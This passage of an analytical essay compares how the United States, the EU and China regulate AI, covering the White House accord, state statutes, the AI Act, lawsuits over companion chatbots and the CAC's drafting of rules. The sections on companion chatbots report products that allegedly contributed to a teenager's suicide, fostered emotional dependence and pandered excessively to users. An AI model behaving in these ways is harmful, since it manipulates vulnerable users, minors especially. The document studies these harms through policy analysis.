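American officials fought one another in court over dieldrin fifty years ago, so this part of the old pattern has lasted, as has the open record. When the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, proposed in July 2026 to declare that federal law displaces statutes like Colorado's, it invited public comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency had no such power. Private lawsuits are also common. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* counts more than 70 infringement suits filed by the end of 2025.

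Federal policy on the most advanced models looks different. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes as creating a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while the final order asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release.

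The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, puts the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

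The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December between officials and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the January date.

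This is close to how Britain restricted dieldrin in the 1960s, when ministers who had no power to impose terms announced those they had agreed with manufacturers. It differs greatly from American procedure of the same period. No agency published a draft of the Accord for comment or compiled a record for a court to review, and a campaign group that finds the terms too weak has no rule to challenge. The British agreements had the advantage that anyone could check compliance, because they ended particular uses of particular chemicals, whereas the Accord's first milestones concern how companies supervise themselves.

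Like the American Accord, the EU's code of practice is voluntary. However, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act, whether or not it has signed the code, while a company that abandons the Accord breaks no federal law. Federal law could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state laws.

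### Is America stricter in practice?

Stringency and enforceability are better kept separate, but Harcourt and colleagues merge them when they call the American approach more stringent because it is more enforceable. A law that requires a one-line notice may be very easy to enforce and still demand almost nothing. How strict a rule seems to a company depends on what it demands, how likely it is to be enforced, and how many of the company's activities it covers.

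In the Exeter summary, Claudio Radaelli, one of the three, names deepfakes, election integrity, content labelling and individual rights as areas where American rules are more concrete and binding. The claim is plausible for these areas, because a state attorney general can prove that a political advertisement lacked a required label far more easily than a European authority can prove that a risk-management process was inadequate.

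Extending the argument to AI regulation as a whole is harder to justify. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well officials will enforce them. These duties bind nobody in 2026, but the delay does not show that the European design is unenforceable. American coverage is also limited. Almost 150 state laws in a year is about three per state, many of them narrow, and a statute in one state does little for residents of another. States can also drop their rules in response to a lawsuit as well as tighten them in response to evidence. Colorado had the broadest American law and gave it up under pressure.

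The audit law in Illinois is better evidence for American strictness. The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the American requirement more onerous than the European one because the EU accepts a developer's own declaration. However, it compares a draft federal bill's audits of the most advanced models with European rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The relevant European text for those models is the code of practice, whose signatories agree to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Illinois is still stricter in one respect, since its audit is compulsory.

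A fair test would take a duty that exists on both sides, such as labelling deepfakes, and compare orders and penalties over the same period. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that in several fields American states have binding rules that are simpler to enforce than most of the AI Act.

The argument about adaptability is somewhat stronger. Philipp Trein, the third of the scholars, says in the Exeter summary that adjusting the Act to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of it. The omnibus became law just over eight months after it was proposed, which is quick for any legislature. It also added a prohibition. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that it banned AI practices that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, so the EU can react to a particular harm much as an American state would. But The Regulatory Review's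 *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* criticises the Commission for rushing the proposal through without full consultation or an impact assessment. The EU also postponed the Act's main duties before they had applied, so it cannot have learned much from how they worked.

The Act provides for learning, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision. In *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) found that these provisions lack a clear technical basis for passing information between the many bodies involved. American states have plainly copied one another, since the laws of California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core obligations. But California's law had been in force for only about six months when Illinois acted, so it is too early to say that the states are learning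 from results.

### Harm to minors from companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and many of their users are teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes such chatbots, and Google in a federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that Character.AI's chatbot was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

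State governments acted after the families did. In 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In October 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. The eight alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for younger users.

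This is ex post control, applied after harm has occurred. It closely fits Kagan's account of adversarial legalism, and it also fits Harcourt and colleagues' description of America as reactive.

Their account fits the European half of the case less well. The AI Act's drafters tried to anticipate AI's hazards but largely missed those of companion chatbots. The Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in a way likely to cause significant harm, and since August 2026 it has required chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions had stressed in May that companies would get no extension on the disclosure duty. But an ordinary companion chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed.

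In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used an older, general statute to order the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted partly because the service did not check ages and could expose children to unsuitable replies. The order came twenty months before Garcia sued, and the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025. Officials acted on a suspected danger to children without waiting for a family to prove injury. This approach was precautionary and typical of the official-led enforcement that Foster found in other fields of EU law.

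European families have had fewer ways to obtain compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but gives them no claim for damages. A separate directive on AI liability was in preparation when the Act passed (Mügge and Saari, *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, 2025), but the Commission withdrew it. Revised product-liability rules may bring Europe somewhat closer to the American position. They expressly cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

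The case illustrates the difference in style but does not measure it. American courts are particularly well suited to lawsuits by bereaved parents, which involve an identifiable victim and a single product to blame. The American approach would probably look weaker if the harm were discrimination by a hiring program, which victims may never notice.

### What the texts say about rights and risk

In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) used a computer to compare the wording of the AI Act with that of recent American executive orders on AI. One technique gives extra weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. Another represents words as points in space, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together, and a third scores the emotional tone of a passage. He found that the American and European texts diverge profoundly in both structure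 and concepts.

The choice of documents is a problem because the AI Act is a statute that places duties on companies, while an executive order is a president's instruction to his own agencies. The two would differ in vocabulary and tone even if one government had written both, so Nizza's result mixes the difference between Europe and America with the difference between kinds of document. Comparing the AI Act with the Illinois or California statutes would remove much of the problem, as would measuring the Act's distance from the Commission's own policy papers on AI. If that distance is about as large as the Act's distance from the executive order, geography explains little of his finding.

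In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that the rights in European technology law are instruments for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. Most legal scholars, including Anu Bradford, hold instead that this law rests on a commitment to fundamental rights. Mei and Sag trace the concern with risk and stability to Europe's long effort to hold together many separate states, and compare European and American law in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They conclude that Europe needs evidence to support its claim that others should copy its model, but not that the American model is better.

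The AI Act's product-safety design supports the view that European AI regulation is not built around individual rights. A law that was would probably let a person wronged by an AI system claim damages, which the Act does not. Yet legislators did add fundamental rights to a body of law that had previously protected health and safety, and the omnibus ban on sexual deepfakes protects the dignity and privacy of identifiable people. Weak protection of rights may also result from bad drafting or concessions to industry, so it does not establish that lawmakers never cared about rights.

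Stability is also a very broad motive. Nearly any regulation manages some risk, so Mei and Sag could have read either a strict AI Act or a lenient one as an effort to preserve stability. Coglianese's warning about circular explanations applies here. Mei and Sag's account is still compatible with a theory of regulatory style, since they too think that Europe's political history shaped how it regulates, though they reject the flattering description of the result.

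### Industry and federalism

An earlier conference version of Harcourt and colleagues' study, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, listed several possible causes of the difference, including pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of the two federations. The simplest possible cause is industry interest. Most of the leading Western AI companies are American, so strict rules put fewer domestic jobs and profits at risk in Europe than in the United States. The Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* describes growing pressure on European regulators from American technology companies, with the Trump administration signalling support. This pressure may help explain the European delays, although European firms also wanted them.

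Industry interest does not explain why California passed the first of the three state laws on advanced models. Many of the AI companies have their headquarters there, so its legislature should have been the last to regulate them if industry interest decided the matter. Industry interest also does not explain why governments chose such different legal forms, because an industry that wants weak rules can get them through a vague standard, a voluntary agreement or no law at all.

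Federal structure explains more of this. The EU has a small budget and few inspectors of its own, and its power to legislate on products comes mainly from its authority over the single market. It is therefore best equipped to make a common product law, which also stops member states from passing 27 different ones. In America, a bill can fail at many points in Congress, and a state may legislate until Congress overrides it. As a result, the national government negotiates with companies while states pass statutes, which is roughly what Harcourt and colleagues found. Trein himself says the American arrangement arose "by accident as much as by design".

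If structure matters this much, a federal statute should change the American pattern quickly, and Congress may test this by passing one. Broadband Breakfast describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois would lose much of their power to experiment with rules for advanced models. In November 2026 one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, proposed making the federal rules a minimum so that more protective state laws would survive. That change would preserve the states' power to experiment, but companies could go to court over which state laws count as more protective.

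## Whether the idea extends to China

The studies of the 1980s compared only democracies, where voters could remove a government, judges could overrule an agency, and companies and campaign groups could organise freely. China is a one-party state, so if its officials make AI rules differently from American and European officials, the reason may be the type of regime rather than a regulatory style. Comparing China with America and Europe cannot establish which explanation is right, because China differs from both in many ways besides its regime.

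Some of Jasanoff's components of regulatory style still apply in China. Officials there collect opinions on draft rules, publish some information and withhold the rest, and settle disputes between ministries. Public participation is harder to compare. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025), in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, interviewed 40 AI experts in the United States, Germany and China, but none of the ten in China came from a campaign group or the media. The researchers found few Chinese civil society groups working on AI, and the journalists who had informally advised them declined to be interviewed. So if no campaign group comments on a Chinese AI rule, an outsider cannot tell whether this reflects a quiet regulatory style or a state that has kept such groups from forming.

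Other one-party states would provide better evidence. If Vietnam, for example, wrote and enforced AI rules much as China does, regime type would be the likelier explanation. Changes within China are also informative, because the Communist Party has ruled throughout and its rule alone cannot explain why regulation was lenient one year and harsh the next.

### How officials draft AI rules

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, saw little sign that Xi Jinping, the Party leader, was directing AI policy, although outsiders often assume he makes every important decision. State media had not described Xi as directing the regulations, and Sheehan could often trace their provisions to think tanks or academics. This evidence is indirect, since a leader can intervene without the newspapers reporting it.

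The main drafter is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content. It first wins the Party leadership's approval to regulate an issue. It then writes a draft, often with experts from institutes attached to other ministries, and publishes it for comment. Finally it recruits other ministries to sign the finished version, which gives them a stake in enforcing it.

The first major measure, on recommendation algorithms, began with the Party's fear of losing control of public debate. That fear led it in 2017 to turn against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms choose what each user saw. While officials were working on the rules, academics and journalists drew attention to the dangerous conditions that scheduling algorithms created for food delivery workers. The final rules require platforms to promote mainstream values, but also to protect those workers and let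 users switch recommendations off.

Companies also have influence. When face-swap videos drew public attention, regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications while policy analysts studied longer-term options (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). During this period, Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral name for deepfakes, and the CAC used the term in its regulation.

The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. Companies complained, and the final version, published three months later, was much less demanding. It also exempted systems that a firm did not offer to the public. In an interview with The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, said the rules changed because the ministries responsible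 for growth had prevailed over the CAC.

Consultation therefore matters in China, at least for companies and rival ministries. In this respect, Chinese rule-making resembles the British practice Vogel described, except that the CAC publishes its drafts. Close consultation with industry evidently occurs in both democracies and one-party states.

The main measures so far each cover a particular use of AI, apart from an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law.

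| In force | Subject | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Registration; users may switch recommendations off |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media | Registration; labels on content that might mislead |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Security assessment and registration before launch for services that can shape opinion |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Visible and embedded labels |
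| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | State support for research; ethical guidelines; stronger risk assessment |
| July 2026 | Human-like AI companions | Limits on emotional dependence; crisis intervention |

Registration connects several of these measures. A developer whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trained and deployed the algorithm, which datasets it used, and how it assessed the security risks. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. Sheehan reports that officials at early meetings understood so little of the technology that company staff had to explain it with metaphors. Such limited understanding is roughly what Brickman's argument about legitimacy predicts for an agency with secure authority, but the field may also just have been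 new to the officials.

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) described the security assessment for generative AI as a licensing requirement, which no other country then had. Like the EU AI Act, it applies ex ante, but a Chinese provider needs officials to approve the service rather than simply declaring its own compliance.

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a general AI law, which Sheehan expected to build on the narrow measures. China instead amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The University of Turku describes this as the first time AI had appeared in national law. The amendment does not replace the separate measures, and officials have continued to add to them. In March 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, several regulators told organisations whose AI work raises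 ethical risks to set up ethics committees. The most sensitive projects also need a review by outside experts. Regulating one use at a time had left gaps, and IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the earlier measures offered little guidance on ethics, autonomous agents or human-like AI.

### Lenient and harsh enforcement

Zhang argues that Chinese regulators tend to do too little and then too much. Officials answer to their superiors rather than to voters or, in most cases, judges, so they watch closely for changes in what the leadership wants. Until late 2020 the leadership favoured internet companies, and agencies largely left them alone despite complaints from competitors. The leadership then signalled a campaign against the largest firms. Agencies competed to show their loyalty and enlarge their powers, and companies rarely resisted. When the ride-hailing firm DiDi listed its shares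 in New York against regulators' advice, the CAC opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. Investment fell sharply, and officials became cautious again.

In 2024 Zhang placed AI in the lenient part of this cycle. Officials had approved 11 firms' services within two weeks of the generative AI measures taking effect, and she knew of no investigation of an AI firm over data violations. She predicted that officials would protect the large AI companies. Later enforcement is broadly consistent with her prediction. Local regulators have acted against unregistered services, and in February 2026 the market regulator publicised cases against people whose websites impersonated DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. But publicised cases are weak evidence of what officials tell large companies in private.

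Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, likewise found that Chinese requirements were perhaps the most onerous of the three on paper but that enforcement was fairly lax. Officials expected large companies to comply fully and informally gave smaller ones more leeway. Chun and colleagues contrasted the 546 AI models registered in China by March 2024 with the more than 500,000 on the American site Hugging Face as evidence that registration slows innovation. That comparison is unsound because anyone can upload a variant of an existing model to Hugging Face, while Chinese registration is for models intended for public use.

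The enforcement gap that Vogel found in America came largely from companies' resistance. According to Zhang, the gap between law and practice in China widens and narrows with political signals from above. The same pattern occurs outside technology. *Governance by uncertainty* (van der Kamp, 2023) describes a state that builds stable, rule-based institutions for environmental enforcement but also launches sudden campaigns that overstep its own laws.

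The habit recurs across very different fields, as the theory of regulatory style would predict. However, Zhang's explanation depends on officials who answer to their superiors and face few checks, and these are features of the regime. Her account explains the swings well but does not show that they are distinctively Chinese.

### The guerrilla policy style

The nearest Chinese counterpart to the theory comes from *Embracing Uncertainty*, which the political scientists Heilmann and Perry wrote around 2010 about economic and social policy. It argues that almost thirty years of revolutionary struggle before 1949 taught Communist leaders to improvise, avoid binding commitments and trust practical trials over theory. The leaders set the goals and local officials find the means. In a typical reform, officials try a risky policy in a few places, extend it if it works, and only then write it into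 national law.

Heilmann and Perry called this a guerrilla policy style and contrasted it with the way constitutional governments tend to anticipate problems and regulate them. It is a policy style in the broad sense, covering much more than regulation. Chinese officials themselves use a similar concept, *zuofeng*, or "work style", so Western scholars did not simply impose the idea. Although Heilmann and Perry admired some of this style, they thought it left officials unaccountable, widened regional inequality and encouraged leaders to ignore damage that appears only later, such as pollution.

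They also addressed the problem of regime type. If Communist institutions produced the guerrilla style, the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies should have had it too, because their formal institutions were much the same as China's. But after Stalin, their leaders tried to consolidate the system and improve it only gradually.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it is brief and does not follow any single policy through both China and the Soviet Union. Heilmann and Perry also traced present-day practices back to their origins, a method that makes continuity easier to find than change. Because the Soviet bloc collapsed long before anyone regulated chatbots, the comparison cannot show how another Communist state would have regulated them.

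AI regulation fits the guerrilla style only in part. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe local pilots in self-driving cars and financial AI that grew into national standards, the pattern Heilmann and Perry had in mind. The CAC, by contrast, issued national rules on synthetic media in November 2022 and drafted new ones within five months because ChatGPT had exposed gaps in the first set. Sheehan calls this approach iterative, but it differs from testing rules locally before adopting them nationally. Registration is also a permanent bureaucratic routine of the sort that guerrilla policy-makers avoid. Heilmann and Perry acknowledged that bureaucratic and legal methods competed with the guerrilla style even under Mao.

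Whether the style has survived Xi's centralisation of power is also disputed. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of Heilmann's later book, *Red Swan*, he saw very different leadership styles in Xi and Deng Xiaoping, who led the reforms after Mao. *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China*, which draws on more than 3,000 local government documents and fieldwork in two cities, concludes that local officials still experiment, because refusing a direct order to do so has become riskier than failing. Those experiments concerned foreign investment. *Explaining policy failure in China* suggests that experimentation directed from above works less well in complex and ambiguous sectors. AI is such a sector, so the record of economic reform may be a poor guide to AI policy.

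### Bradford's three models

The best-known classification of digital regulation comes from Anu Bradford, who describes the American model as market-driven, the European as rights-driven and the Chinese as state-driven. These labels refer mainly to what each government values, whereas a regulatory style is how it controls firms. A government can protect rights through private lawsuits or inspectors. The market-driven label covers both the White House's voluntary Accord and the lawsuits against chatbot companies, which are almost opposite ways of controlling a firm.

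According to the University of Turku, the scholar Wenlong Li thinks models of national regulatory style miss the competing interests inside each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. The struggle over China's generative AI rules supports his objection. The label "state-driven" applies equally to the Cyberspace Administration of China and the ministries that promote growth, so it cannot explain why the draft was strict and the final version was not.

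*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. If the models described governments' concerns accurately, the two countries' documents should also have named rather different dangers. The paper cites earlier work that found a difference in method, with America relying on prohibitions and China on licensing for certain systems. Together, these findings suggest that the two countries differ more in procedure than in the risks they recognise. But governments can recognise the same risk and give it very different priority, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded.

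Chun and colleagues placed China between the United States and Europe, combining European-style central direction with American-style competition among provinces and companies. They also observed that Biden's order, although it left the work to more than 50 federal bodies, was closer to the top-down methods of Brussels and Beijing than American rule-making usually is. So a government can adopt another's procedure while keeping its own aims. But their comparison dates from October 2024, and the American policies it describes no longer apply.

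Richter and colleagues tested more directly whether each country has a single outlook. They asked interviewees about "sociotechnical imaginaries", Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions help to sustain. They found several competing visions in every country. Some Americans wanted to win a race for global dominance, while others, especially in universities and campaign groups, saw AI as an ordinary tool that people must take responsibility for. Germans disagreed about whether regulation would secure Europe's place in the market or endanger it.

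Chinese interviewees often described AI as a trustworthy remedy for social problems and looked to the central government to keep it safe. But some criticised the government's support for large companies, complained that ethics work was largely for show, and praised the EU's data protection law as a "perfect protocol". Experts in all three countries spoke of a race that their own country might lose.

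These findings are evidence against treating each country as having one set of values, but they are weaker evidence about regulation. The study covered Germany rather than the whole EU, seven of its ten Chinese interviewees were academics, and it examined visions of the future rather than rules. Richter and colleagues also used Bradford's classification to describe the countries before they began, so their study does not independently confirm it. The findings show that people within a country disagree, but Bradford could still be right about whose view usually prevails.

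### China's rules on AI companions

Chinese officials responded to companion chatbots with what the University of Cologne calls the first national regulation dedicated to human-like AI services. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

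China's rules on AI companions cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not customer service, education or office tools. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that providers must remind users to reflect on their use after two continuous hours, show a warning when someone seems dependent, and intervene in a crisis. 吳 (2026), in *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰*, adds that the rules restrict virtual intimate relationships for minors. Providers must also undergo security assessments and register their algorithms.

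California's law requires a similar reminder but relies partly on injured users to sue, while the Chinese measures rely mainly on officials and on providers' own safeguards. The evidence behind the Chinese measures includes a 2025 survey, cited by Xinhua, of more than 8,500 minors, in which over a fifth said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey is a reason for concern but not the proof of injury that an American lawsuit would need, so the Chinese response was precautionary, like the Italian order against Replika. This precaution fits poorly with Heilmann and Perry's contrast between Chinese improvisation and Western anticipation.

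*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised human-like agents in their chatbots before the measures took effect. The measures forbid providers to pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence, and a company that cannot tell how officials will interpret those terms has good reason to withdraw a feature. The feature also may not have mattered much to the companies. Its withdrawal shows that the measures changed what companies offered, but not whether teenagers are better off.

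The list of forbidden content in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) begins with threats to national security and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, before turning to self-harm. One-party rule explains that first item well. It does not explain the reminder after two hours, since California's democratic legislature had already adopted a similar requirement. It is harder to tell whether one-party rule or regulatory style explains the reliance on officials for enforcement. A one-party state has reason to keep enforcement out of private hands, but Italy relied on officials too.
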